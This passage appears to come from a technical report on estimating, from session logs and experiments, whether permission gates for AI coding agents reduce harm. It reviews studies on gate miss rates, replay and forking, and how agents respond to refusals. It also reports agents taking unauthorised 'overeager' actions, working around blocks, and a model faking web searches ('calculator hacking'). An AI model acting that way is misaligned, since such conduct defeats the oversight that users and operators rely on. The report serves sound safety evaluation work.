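In the example, *p* is 5.33%. If blocking prevents harm in 90% of the 160 harmful sessions, it prevents 144 harms. The gate then helps only if it makes fewer than 144 of the 2,840 harmless sessions (about 5.1%) harmful.

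Vasudev and colleagues tested a critic, a small model that predicts during a session whether the agent will fail. It was accurate on held-out records, with an AUROC of 0.94, so it would rate a randomly chosen failing case as more likely to fail than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or gave it a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, this reduced one agent's success rate by at least about 26 percentage points but hardly affected another's in the best setting. So the critic's accuracy on records didn't show whether using it would help. A gate's refusal probably makes a harmless session harmful much less often than a critic's interruption makes a successful task fail, so *d* should be smaller for a gate, but we can't confirm this from the log.

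### Checking that the two versions match

The split assumes that the gate decides using only what the log contains, that the agent and its users behave the same way until the first block, and that sessions don't affect one another.

#### What the gate sees

Some gates use information from outside the transcript. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code runs a command called git status before any action that might discard uncommitted work, and gives its gate information about what could be lost. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the gate also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public or private. An analyst who later runs the gate on old records can't repeat these checks on the files as they were. If the log doesn't include the results, the analyst may put the first block at the wrong step or miss it.

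The log can also contain more than the gate would have received. If a user tells Claude Code not to upload anything, its gate treats the instruction as a reason to block uploads. But the agent's software shortens long transcripts, and doing so can remove the user's message. An analyst who gives the gate the full transcript would then record a block that wouldn't have happened live.

To test this condition, the company can list every input to the gate and check that the log stores each one as it was at the time. If something is missing, the company can run the gate alongside the live agent and record its decisions without enforcing them.

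A gate that uses a language model may give different answers to the same input. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, recorded the actions of three coding agents and resubmitted them to the agents' own gates without running the actions. Claude Code's gate decided three times on each of 24 actions that exceeded what the user had authorised, and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The split still works for a gate like this, but *A*, *F* and *q*₀ become averages over its possible decisions. The company should run the gate over the log several times and average the counts.

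The analyst also needs to reproduce what happens when the gate returns no result. For example, Claude Code denies an action if the server's safety check times out. These blocks happen live but won't appear when the analyst runs the gate over the records on a more reliable connection, so *F* will be too low.

#### How the agent and its users behave

Companies may change other settings when they install a gate. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, replaces routine approval prompts with a gate and also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. An agent that asks fewer questions may act differently from the logged agent well before the gate blocks anything.

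Yang and colleagues show how much changing the initial request can matter. With the original requests, the three agents did 128 tasks each, and 91 of the 384 runs ended with unauthorised changes. The agents then redid the tasks with a statement added to each request saying which objects they were allowed to change, and none of them proposed an unauthorised action. If a company installs a gate and clarifies its instructions at the same time, the old log can't predict *A* or *F* for the new combination, and most of the improvement might come from the instructions.

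Users can change as well, since an engineer who trusts the gate may give the agent riskier tasks or read its plans less carefully. The old log can't rule this out, but early live data can reveal it. Whether a session has a first block depends only on what happens before that block, so if users behave as before, the share of sessions with a block should stay the same after the company switches the gate on. Out of 10,000 gated sessions, about 300 should contain a block, and chance alone would rarely take the count outside 265 to 335. If the count were 450, the company would know that something had changed. A count near 300 is only mildly reassuring, because two changes can offset each other.

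#### Whether sessions affect one another

Suppose one session deletes a shared folder and a later session finds nothing to delete. If the gate had blocked the first deletion, the second session would have found the folder and might have deleted it. The log shows the second session as harmless, so the company would underestimate *A* if the gate would have allowed the second deletion.

User settings can also carry over from one session to the next. When Claude Code first tries to read a file outside the project in auto mode, it asks the user, who can choose to block all such reads in that session and every later one. Those later sessions then differ from the logged ones from the start.

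The company can check how many of its sessions share files, servers or settings with earlier ones. If many do, it can treat all the sessions in one workspace as a single long session and split it at the first block. This makes the comparison valid again, but it leaves much less of the log before the split. For example, if the gate fires independently in 3% of sessions, about 46% of workspaces with 20 sessions will have at least one block.

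### Gates that only end the session

With a stop-only gate, the agent does nothing after *τ*. If stopping itself causes no harm, *q* is zero and the gated harm rate is 0.04%. The log also shows that the gate would cut short 2,840 sessions that would have ended harmlessly, or 2.84% of the total. If the log records when each task was finished, the company can calculate the gated success rate too.

Goel, Dann and Brunskill (2017) give the theory behind this in *Sample Efficient Policy Search for Optimal Stopping Domains*, which studies problems where the only decision at each step is whether to stop or continue. A record of a process that ran to the end shows what any stopping rule would have achieved, because an analyst can cut the record where the rule would have stopped.

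In one of their examples, they used about 1,000 airline ticket price histories to choose a rule for when to stop waiting and buy, then tested it on about 2,000 later ones. A ticket between New York and Minneapolis cost $351 on average under their best rule, compared with $380 when bought immediately and $631 when bought on the departure date. The analysis needs no weights if one traveller's decision to wait doesn't affect the price.

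The same records can evaluate many rules at once. To estimate the value of every rule in a class to within *ε*, Goel and colleagues need a number of full records on the order of

(*V*_max / *ε*)² × (*d* × log *H* + log(1/*δ*)),

where *V*_max is the largest possible return, *H* is the number of steps, *δ* is the accepted chance of error and *d* measures how flexible the class of rules is. Increasing the length from 50 steps to 500 raises log *H* by only about 60%, whereas the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

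This general guarantee is too loose for rare harms. Measuring a harm rate to within 0.01 percentage points makes (1/*ε*)² alone equal to 100 million. For a single gate chosen in advance, the ordinary confidence interval around 40 harms in 100,000 sessions is much tighter. But a company that tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the fewest harms will tend to pick one whose low count is partly luck. It should choose the threshold using one half of the log and estimate the harm rate using the other.

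*SafeMCP* applies the same reasoning to AI agents. The researchers ran an unguarded agent on 144 cases from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. GPT-4o classified each session as safe or unsafe, and the researchers then tested most of the guards on these records. They argue that, for guards that can only stop the agent, testing on records matches live behaviour.

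They tested two other systems live because both change what the agent does next. One makes the agent propose a new action after a refusal, and the other removes risky tools before the agent chooses.

The argument is sound if stopping does no harm, but the researchers' safety score can be too generous. The score is 1 minus the share of all sessions that were unsafe and that the guard failed to flag. It doesn't account for when the flag came, so a guard that flags an email after the agent has sent it scores as well as one that flags it beforehand. The company avoids this mistake by including in *A* the harm done before the block.

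#### When stopping doesn't prevent the harm

A half-finished task can cause damage. Suppose the agent takes a service offline to update it, and the gate refuses the command that would restart it. In the ungated log, the service is back within a minute, but with the gate it would stay down until somebody noticed. Goel and colleagues' method assumes that the analyst can calculate the result of stopping from what has happened so far, but the ungated log contains no example of an abandoned update.

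Blocks do leave tasks unfinished in practice. When Yang and colleagues reran their tasks with clearer instructions, one agent, Qwen Code, kept trying to write to its memory files. Its gate denied the writes, and the agent left tasks incomplete. Only 49% of its tasks ended in the correct state, compared with 94% and 99% for the other two agents. An unfinished task isn't necessarily harmful. Qwen Code could continue after a denial, but a gate that ended the session would also leave tasks unfinished.

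The company can ask an engineer to review a random sample of the 3,000 stopping points and judge whether it would be safe to leave everything as it was. If 300 reviews found no danger, *q* would be below about 1% with 95% confidence, and the gated harm rate would be below about 0.07%. Both bounds depend on the engineer recognising a dangerous half-finished state, which may be difficult from a transcript.

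Some harm is already under way when the gate acts. At step 3, an agent might schedule a deletion for midnight, then trigger the gate at step 5. The log records the harm after the block, but ending the session doesn't cancel the deletion. The company should therefore date each harm by the action that caused it.

A user whose session has ended still has a task to finish, so she may also reword the request or run the command herself. Claude Code lets users approve a recently blocked action so the agent can retry it. If half of the 160 harms happened anyway in one of these ways, the total would be 120 harms and the rate 0.12%, three times the stop-only estimate. Counting harm per task rather than per session would capture these cases, but the company would have to follow each task until someone finished it or gave up. The ungated log can't show how many users would try again.

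### How often a gate misses dangerous actions

A gate that misses more dangerous actions has a larger *A*. An analyst can test for misses on recorded actions because the gate decides before the action runs. In March 2026, Anthropic published such a test of the gate in Claude Code's auto mode. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, first gives a yes or no answer. The model then reasons more carefully about the flagged actions and makes the final decision.

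| Test set | Actions | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The test set of these actions is the closest to the company's problem, but also the smallest. The gate missed 17% of them, about 9 of 52, which gives a 95% interval from 9% to 30%. The interval for the synthetic attempts is much narrower, from 4.4% to 7.3%, because there are more of them, but they don't show how often the gate misses real overeager actions.

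The way Anthropic collected the 52 actions adds uncertainty that the interval leaves out. They came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. If those are harder for the gate to recognise, the true miss rate is higher than 17%. For example, if there were as many unnoticed actions as noticed ones and the gate missed half of them, the overall miss rate would be about 34%. The true rate could instead be lower than 17% if people mostly flagged unusually difficult cases, though that seems less likely for actions an employee noticed and denied.

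Anthropic also used these actions to tune the fast filter and to compare different inputs for the gate. A gate usually does better on the cases used to develop it than on new ones, so this is another reason to expect more misses elsewhere.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gate identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

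The miss rate depends heavily on how clearly users say what they allow. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a miss rate of 81% for the same product on deliberately ambiguous tasks. They say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure because the workload was different. On the same benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that the gates of three products missed between 54% and 93% of unauthorised actions. None of the gates blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

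Of the 143 unauthorised actions in that study, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool outputs. When the researchers added the rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, the miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The lower rates are a best case, because the researchers wrote the rules from the benchmark's answer key and a real user would probably leave some out.

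A lower miss rate doesn't always mean better judgement either. When Yang and colleagues replaced the model in Claude Code's gate with a stronger one, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. But the new model refused all 197 requests for a second, more careful check, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Anthropic has since strengthened its gate and compared it with human reviewers (see "Comparing sessions with and without the gate"), but the company's own log is still the better source for *A*. The gate failed to act before 40 of the 200 harms in the log, a miss rate of 20% with a 95% interval of 15% to 26%. This interval is narrower than the one from Anthropic's 52 actions, and the data come from the company's own tasks. However, the log includes only the harms that somebody noticed. The company could look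 for others by auditing a random sample of the sessions it labelled harmless, although it would need a large sample to find harms this rare.

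## What happens in a session after a block

The company's log gives the harm before the first block and the break-even rate of 5.33%. It doesn't give *q*, the share of blocked sessions that still end in harm, because *q* depends on what the agent does after it is blocked.

### How agents respond to a refusal

After a gate blocks a call, the agent can revise its plan, ask the user, give up, or pursue the same goal another way. *LEANGUARD* gives an example from a simulated shop. Text planted in a tool's output misleads the agent into trying to bill a price difference to an attacker's gift card. The gate blocks the call because the customer hasn't confirmed and the card isn't on the account. The agent then asks the customer, and the gate allows the new call.

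Whichever response the agent chooses, the rest of the recorded session no longer applies. Suppose the agent deleted a folder at step 12, then spent 38 more steps rebuilding the project without it. If the gate had blocked the deletion, the folder would still exist at step 13 and the agent's transcript would contain a refusal. Steps 13 to 50 and the recorded outcome show only what happened after the deletion.

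The gate doesn't necessarily increase harm when an agent works around its refusals. If the agent always reached the same result by other means, at the same risk, *q* would equal the break-even rate and the gate would make no difference. If the agent did so in a random half of the blocked sessions and the rest ended harmlessly, *q* would be about 2.7%. The gate increases harm only if the agent's workarounds are more dangerous than the commands the gate refused, or if leaving the task unfinished causes damage. For example, if the agent used a cruder method in 30% of blocked sessions and 20% of those ended in harm, *q* would be at least 6%.

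Agents built on different models can respond very differently to the same refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) compared an ordinary search tool, which always returned something, with one that could refuse. On unanswerable questions, three agents declined to answer in 24.4% of cases with the ordinary tool and 83.7% with the one that could refuse. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the share rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, although an instruction in the prompt raised it to 17.3%. These figures can't be used as estimates of *q*, because a search tool is not a safety gate and the only damage here was a wrong answer.

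The wording of a refusal matters too. In *LEANGUARD*, agents recovered from 34 denied actions when the gate said only that the call had not run, and from 48 when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The hints also reduced repeated attempts at blocked calls. A judge model found rule-breaking in 9.7% of sessions without a gate, 5.6% with bare refusals and 6.5% with hints. The last two figures are close, and the researchers ran each task only once per setup with some randomness, so two runs of the same task could differ even before any refusal.

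A measured *q* therefore applies to one agent, one gate and one refusal message. If the company replaces the model behind its agent, it has to measure *q* again.

### The replay gap

Replay means judging a new policy on recorded situations, assuming that those situations would still have arisen under it. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how badly this assumption fails when a different model takes over partway through a session. Developers switch models to save money, sending each step to the cheapest model that can handle it, and often evaluate the switching rule on logged outputs.

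The experiment used bug-fixing tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and two models, Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-14B. One model first worked on a task until it stopped. Gonuguntla then replayed its recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment, up to a point 30% or 70% of the way through. From there, the other model took over in one copy, while the original model continued in a second copy as the control. Both models had the same history. The study took about 900 runs.

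Gonuguntla reran 11,702 commands in the rebuilt environment, and 99.99% returned the same status code as in the record, so errors in the reconstruction can't explain what followed.

The table compares each continuation with the original one. "Actions changed" is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of commands into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. "States still valid" is the share of the recorded continuation that came before the first difference.

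| Switch | Point in the session | Actions changed: control | Actions changed: switch | States still valid: control | States still valid: switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large model | 30% | 67% | 94% | 27% | 3% |
| Small to large model | 70% | 49% | 75% | 63% | 34% |
| Large to small model | 30% | 23% | 90% | 74% | 8% |
| Large to small model | 70% | 16% | 61% | 86% | 39% |

After an early switch, only 3% to 8% of the recorded states were still valid. In about three quarters of these cases, the new model's first command differed from the recorded one.

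In the controls, the small model departed from its own record in more than 90% of forks, even though Gonuguntla had set both models to always choose the most likely token. The cause seems to be reduced numerical precision and batching in the software that ran it. Much of the 94% change in the first row would therefore have happened without a switch. The third row is clearer evidence of the switch's effect, because the large model usually stayed close to its own record without a switch, and the switch raised the change from 23% to 90%.

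The company would face the same problem if it reran a logged session with the gate and got a different result. The agent might have behaved differently even without the gate, so the company also needs to rerun the session without it from the same point.

#### Replay and the final outcome

Different commands can lead to the same result, so Gonuguntla also compared outcomes. In five cases, across three tasks, the switch changed whether the agent solved the task. The outcome did not change in any of the 359 control runs.

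She then tested a replay method that uses the new model's own logged run on the same task to predict the result of a switch. It agreed with the real result in 97% to 100% of cases, but only because almost every run failed. Only five cases involved a predicted or actual success, and the method got all five wrong. It predicted failure for three switches that succeeded and success for two that failed. A rule that always predicted failure would have got two of the five right.

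Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but high overall agreement is misleading here, as it is for rare harms, so the company should check any prediction method separately on the harmful sessions.

#### From a change of model to a gate

The study used one benchmark, small models that solved 0% to 3% of tasks, and a tight limit on how much text the models could read. More importantly, it tested switching models rather than using a gate. The agent's later commands might change less after a block than after a switch, because a gate changes one result and the same model continues, while a new model makes every later decision differently.

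The recorded states still become invalid as soon as the gate blocks a command, because that command never runs. A replay evaluation has to assume that skipping the command doesn't affect the outcome, even though the whole reason for installing the gate is to prevent the command's harmful effect.

Forking would be a good way to study a gate. The company could rebuild a session at its first block, run the command in one copy and return a refusal in the other, then let the same agent continue in both. Over many sessions, the difference in harm would estimate *q* minus the break-even rate. The company would have to copy the environment, which is fairly easy for a code repository in a container but not for a live database or a colleague who answers messages.

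### Gates tested live

Researchers can also learn what follows a block by running the whole agent with and without a gate in a test environment. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, using gates in which a language model predicts the consequences of each proposed action. They compared each agent without predictions, with predictions it could request and ignore, and with a gate that blocked actions predicted to have dangerous consequences. After a block, the agent received feedback and proposed another action, which the gate also checked.

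The table shows the change from no predictions to blocking. Safety adherence and task completion are scores out of 100 on digital office tasks. The last two columns come from simulated household tasks, where "safe success" means the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks.

| Model | Safety adherence | Task completion | Failed actions | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 to 85.1 | 83.6 to 82.4 | 21.8% to 17.0% | 23.0% to 22.4% |
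| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 to 72.2 | 88.1 to 88.2 | 9.9% to 11.3% | 20.4% to 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 to 74.5 | 85.7 to 77.3 | 8.4% to 8.6% | 28.3% to 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 to 78.3 | 89.8 to 85.2 | 6.1% to 12.7% | 27.5% to 26.0% |

Blocking improved safety adherence for all four models on the office tasks, but improved safe success on the household tasks for only one. The rate of failed actions doubled for GPT-5.6-Terra. These are actions that couldn't run, for example because a precondition wasn't met, so the rate doesn't measure harm. The agent may have replaced workable actions with ones that failed.

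In one household session, the agent was about to pour water when the system warned of a risk. The agent tried a precaution that turned out to be impossible, then went back to pouring. This sequence could not have appeared in the ungated log.

The researchers also changed the feedback to see whether its content mattered. When they replaced the explanations with unrelated text but kept the risk judgements, Qwen3.5-27B's safety adherence rose by another 3.5 points and its task completion fell by 10.5. They then reversed the gate, so that it blocked what the predictor rated safe and allowed what it rated dangerous. Safety adherence reached 90.1, higher than with the working gate, but task completion fell to 13.7. Someone choosing between the two gates from a live trial that measured only safety would therefore have picked the reversed one.

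In another version, the system ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and based its feedback on the actual result instead of a prediction. Safety adherence was about the same, at 84.7. Even with accurate checks on single actions, the agent went on to break rules in some sessions, since an action can be safe in itself and lead to a later one that isn't.

These live tests show that a gate's effect depends on the agent and the task, but they don't provide a value of *q* for the company. The adherence score deducts points according to the type and number of violations, so it isn't a harm rate. It also combines violations from before and after the first block.

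#### Good judgements, small effect

In *OSGuard*, the best gate correctly classified 79.9% of 324 recorded actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The researchers then used the same gate in live sessions on 45 computer tasks, each with a safe route and a tempting unsafe one.

The agent completed 28 tasks safely both with and without the gate, while unsafe completions fell only from 17 to 15 with it. Of the two sessions that were no longer unsafe, one became a safe success and the other ended when the agent ran out of retries. The gate also stopped one session that had succeeded safely without it.

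Part of the explanation is that the recorded actions were easier to judge. On the recorded actions from this kind of risky task, the gate was right only 50% of the time. Testing the gate on the company's own log would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't show whether a correct block leads to a safe ending.

### Random rejection as a control

A live comparison between an agent with a gate and one without combines two effects, because the gate both selects which actions to block and interrupts the agent. Interruptions alone could reduce harm, because an agent that spends time on refused actions carries out fewer others. They could also increase harm by leaving tasks half finished. Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *WAtcher* with a second gate that rejected actions at random, as often as the first.

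The agent controls a robot arm by proposing short movements of 16 commands. A safety module called Safe-Guard estimates the risk of each movement from a predicted image of its result. If the risk is too high, the robot retreats towards an earlier position and the agent proposes a new movement. After three rejections in a row, the robot stops.

The researchers ran four simulated tasks in standard and randomised scenes, with 160 trials per version. Safe-Guard rejected 5.4% of movements, so the random gate rejected each movement with that probability. They also tested a perfect detector, which used the simulator to reject exactly the movements that would cause a hazard.

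| Version | Hazardous trials, standard scenes | Hazardous trials, randomised scenes | Hazardous trials out of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 21.3% | 27.5% | 39 |
| Random rejection | 18.8% | 25.0% | 35 |
| Safe-Guard | 6.3% | 10.0% | 13 |
| Perfect detector | 2.5% | 3.8% | 5 |

Safe-Guard prevented 26 hazards. Random rejection prevented 4, which could easily be chance. The other 22 came from choosing the right movements to reject, and that difference is too large to be chance. Without the random-rejection control, a critic could have argued that the robot was safer only because it moved less.

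The control also allows a fair comparison between gates, because neither can look better merely by rejecting more movements. When the researchers set an alternative monitor to reject the same share of movements as Safe-Guard, 21 trials were hazardous, compared with 13 for Safe-Guard.

#### What the rejected movements would have done

The simulator can return to a saved state, so the researchers ran all 208 movements that Safe-Guard had rejected. Only 47 of them would have caused a hazard. The other 161 were false alarms, which had little effect because the robot responded to each with a harmless retreat that took 1.4 seconds on average. The success rate didn't fall.

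In a larger test with 400 trials, Safe-Guard reduced the number of hazardous trials from 108 to 39. The researchers traced the first hazard in each of the 39:

| Cause of the first hazard | Trials |
|---|---|
| Safe-Guard allowed a hazardous movement | 22 |
| An earlier allowed movement had set up the hazard | 12 |
| The hazard began during a retreat or stop | 2 |
| Unclear | 3 |

The robot's response to a block therefore seldom caused a hazard directly. This finding is less reassuring for a coding agent, because the researchers designed the robot's retreat in advance, while a coding agent decides for itself what to do after a refusal.

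After a retreat, the robot often proposed a similar movement again, which gave the gate more chances to miss a hazard. Safe-Guard caught 82% of hazardous proposals in the larger test. If an agent makes three hazardous proposals and the gate's errors are independent, the chance of catching all three is 55%. Errors on near-identical proposals are probably not independent, so the true chance is likely to be higher. If its agent can keep trying after a block, the company should still count misses per session as well as per action.

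#### A random control for the company's gate

Nearly all of the actions in the company's log are harmless, so rejecting actions at random would mainly measure the harm that interruptions cause. If harm rose, the company would know that refusals themselves are risky for its agent. That risk matters because 2,840 of the 3,000 sessions that the company's own gate would interrupt ended harmlessly in the log.

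Most of a coding agent's actions are routine, such as reading files, so a control that blocks actions at random would mostly block those, even if it matched the gate's rejection rate. The gate mainly blocks actions such as deletions, and an agent may respond quite differently when it can't delete a folder than when it can't read a file. A better control would choose at random among actions of the same type as those the gate blocks, at similar points in the session. It would still refuse legitimate work, so the company would need to keep it small or run it in a test environment.

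### Simulating deployment from real conversations

Test environments contain tasks that researchers invented, and a company's users may ask for something else. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) describes a method that starts from real conversations. The researchers take a recent ChatGPT conversation and delete everything after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

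The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The tests on earlier releases were retrospective.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

The usual alternative is to test a model on difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only nine kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or extremism. Across three releases, the real rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

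A simpler baseline, which assumed that every rate would stay as it had been for the previous model, was much harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were closer than this baseline for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but their average score was no better (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed substantially, but a developer can't rely on it only in those cases because nobody knows before release which rates will change.

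In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation predicted a fall from the previous model's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled. An error of this size in the company's harm rate would easily reverse its decision about the gate.

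#### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on openings from its own conversations after release. Write *R*(old) for its simulated rate on the previous model's conversations, *R*(new) for its simulated rate on its own, and *R*(real) for the rate in actual use. Then

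*R*(old) / *R*(real) = [*R*(old) / *R*(new)] × [*R*(new) / *R*(real)].

The first ratio on the right is the error from using old conversations. The second is the error from the environment, because its numerator and denominator use the same model and the same source of conversations. The two errors can partly cancel if one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5 times instead of 21 times. The researchers suspect the main problem was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves real users, and they have since corrected it. They excluded conversations with file attachments and all traffic from Codex, so the result is weak evidence of how large the environment error would be for a coding agent.

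The company could check its own simulation in a similar way before it has any gated sessions. It would restart the ungated agent at the 3,000 points where the gate would have blocked a command, let the command run and count the harms. Based on the log, about 5.33% of these sessions should end in harm. If only 2% did, the company would know that the simulation was missing harms and that it shouldn't trust the simulation's value of *q* either.

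#### Simulating the tools

To avoid running an untested agent on real systems, Williams and colleagues used a language model to produce the tools' responses. They tested it on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex.

The simulator could consult the original session and a database of earlier tool calls with their results. It could also run commands in a copy of the code from the time of the session, and it had read-only access to network services. To test its realism, the researchers showed another model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The model picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A model that couldn't tell the two apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time.

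This is impressive, but it measures whether the sessions look real to a language model. A simulator could pass the test and still get rare harms wrong, for example by reporting that a backup exists when it doesn't. The original session also becomes less useful when the new agent takes a very different path, as it may after a refusal. The copy of the code is probably the more useful aid for evaluating a gate, because commands run in it actually change files.

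#### What the method can tell the company about its gate

OpenAI used the method to compare models, but the company could adapt it to a gate. It would take each of the 3,000 logged sessions up to the blocked command, insert the refusal that the gate would have sent, and let the same agent continue. This would estimate *q*, the main quantity missing from the log.

Starting at the first block also makes the harms less rare. OpenAI says that its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. But if *q* were 2%, the company's 3,000 continuations would contain about 60 harms. The margin of error from chance alone would then run from roughly 1.5% to 2.6%, well below the break-even rate. Errors in the simulated environment would probably affect the estimate more than the number of sessions would.

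OpenAI's forecasts and tool simulations cover a single turn, which ends when the model hands control back to the user. The researchers simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement, but they were forecasting misbehaviour in chat replies. Later turns could matter much more after a block. If the agent asks for permission, whether harm follows depends on the user's answer, which comes after the simulation ends.

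One turn can still reveal how often the agent asks, gives up or tries another command, and the company can run its gate on the new command too. Suppose that the agent gives up harmlessly in 70% of the simulated sessions and nothing is known about how the other 30% end. The worst-case harm rate is then

0.04% + 3% × 30% = 0.94%,

compared with 3.04% when the company knows nothing about what follows a block. That is a large improvement, but still almost five times the ungated rate of 0.2%. To approve the gate, the company would have to follow the remaining sessions to their end, including the users' replies. Even then, the simulation would miss how users change their habits over many sessions once they know the gate is there (see "Comparing sessions with and without the gate").

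## Hidden causes behind logged decisions

Even a log with many examples of a cautious action can mislead an analyst about that action if the log omits a confounder, something that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

Suppose an AI agent's operators decide, for each of 1,000 requests, whether to ask the user for confirmation before the agent acts. Half the requests concern live systems and half test systems. The operators know which is which, but the log doesn't record it. They ask for confirmation in 80% of the live cases and 20% of the test cases.

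| System (not in the log) | Confirmation | Requests | Harm rate | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Yes | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Live | No | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Test | Yes | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Test | No | 400 | 0% | 0 |

Confirmation reduces harm, but the log doesn't show this without the first column, because the operators asked for confirmation mostly where harm was likely. The harm rate is 4% for both confirmed and unconfirmed requests (20 in 500 each). If the operators always asked, 5% of the 500 live requests would end in harm, which is 2.5% of all requests. If they never asked, 10% of all requests would.

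A stronger habit of asking for confirmation in live cases rather than test cases would make confirmation look dangerous. If the operators asked in 95% of live cases and 5% of test cases, the log would show harm in 4.75% of cases with confirmation and 1% of cases without it.

The methods in the earlier sections don't correct this. An analyst who estimates propensities from the log gets 0.5 for every request. Each confirmed request then has a weight of 2, and the estimate for always asking is 20 × 2 / 1,000 = 4%. An outcome model fitted to the same log also predicts 4%. A doubly robust estimator combines the propensities and the outcome model, but it fails too because the missing column makes both wrong and at least one must be right.

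If the log recorded the kind of system, each confirmed live request would have a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the estimate would be 20 × 1.25 / 1,000 = 2.5%, which is correct. Recording the cause is the best remedy, but someone has to think of it before the decisions are made.

### When the agent made the choice

The problem disappears if the agent itself made the choice, the log contains everything the agent saw, and the company saved the propensities. A language model's choice depends on the text it receives and on random sampling. If the agent asked more often on live systems, that text must have contained some clue, such as a server's name, and the log contains it as well. The saved propensities are then 0.8 for live requests and 0.2 for test ones, so the weights are correct even if the analyst never notices the clue.

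This is another reason to keep the exact propensities. An analyst who estimates them from a summary that omits the server's name will get 0.5 and 4% again.

Outcome models can fail even when the logged decisions were random. Bruns-Smith (2022) points out in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* that many methods are still biased if a hidden condition lasts the whole session. The hidden condition affects what happens next, and earlier steps contain clues about it that a description of the current situation leaves out. Importance sampling does not have this bias.

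### How hidden causes return

Automatic decisions can also depend on things outside the log. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019) note in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that automated policies in technology firms use unlogged features, and that complex software often introduces confounding. This could happen with an AI agent in at least three ways.

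Human approvals are probably the most serious case, because the transcript rarely includes a person's reasons and nobody can log a person's propensity to refuse. A company whose engineers answer approval prompts might use their logged refusals to estimate *q*, the harm rate after a block. But an engineer is more likely to refuse a command when she is following the session closely, and she can then also stop the agent's next attempt. A gate will often refuse when nobody is watching, so the estimate would make the gate's refusals look safer than they are.

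Truncating or redacting logged context is a problem when it removes text the agent read. Suppose the logging system removes server names for privacy. Propensities saved at the time are still correct, but an analyst who recomputes them from the redacted text will get different numbers. The analyst also needs the cautious version's probabilities for the same situations, and those depend on the missing text.

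Routing between models can recreate the example almost exactly. Suppose a service sends risky requests to a stronger model, which asks for confirmation more often. If the log doesn't record which model answered, the analyst will pool the two models' decisions and conclude that asking does little. Logging the propensity of the model that made the choice fixes this.

Users who choose their own safety settings are a further source of confounding (see "Comparing sessions with and without the gate").

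### How strong the hidden cause would have to be

If a company can't record the hidden cause, it can still use sensitivity analysis to find out how much that cause could distort its estimate of the harm rate. The company assumes a limit on the cause's influence and calculates the range of harm rates possible within that limit.

The most common version, the marginal sensitivity model, uses odds. The odds of an action are its probability divided by the probability of not taking it. As Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, state the limit, for every action, situation and value of the hidden cause,

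1/Γ ≤ (true odds of the action) / (odds computed from the log) ≤ Γ.

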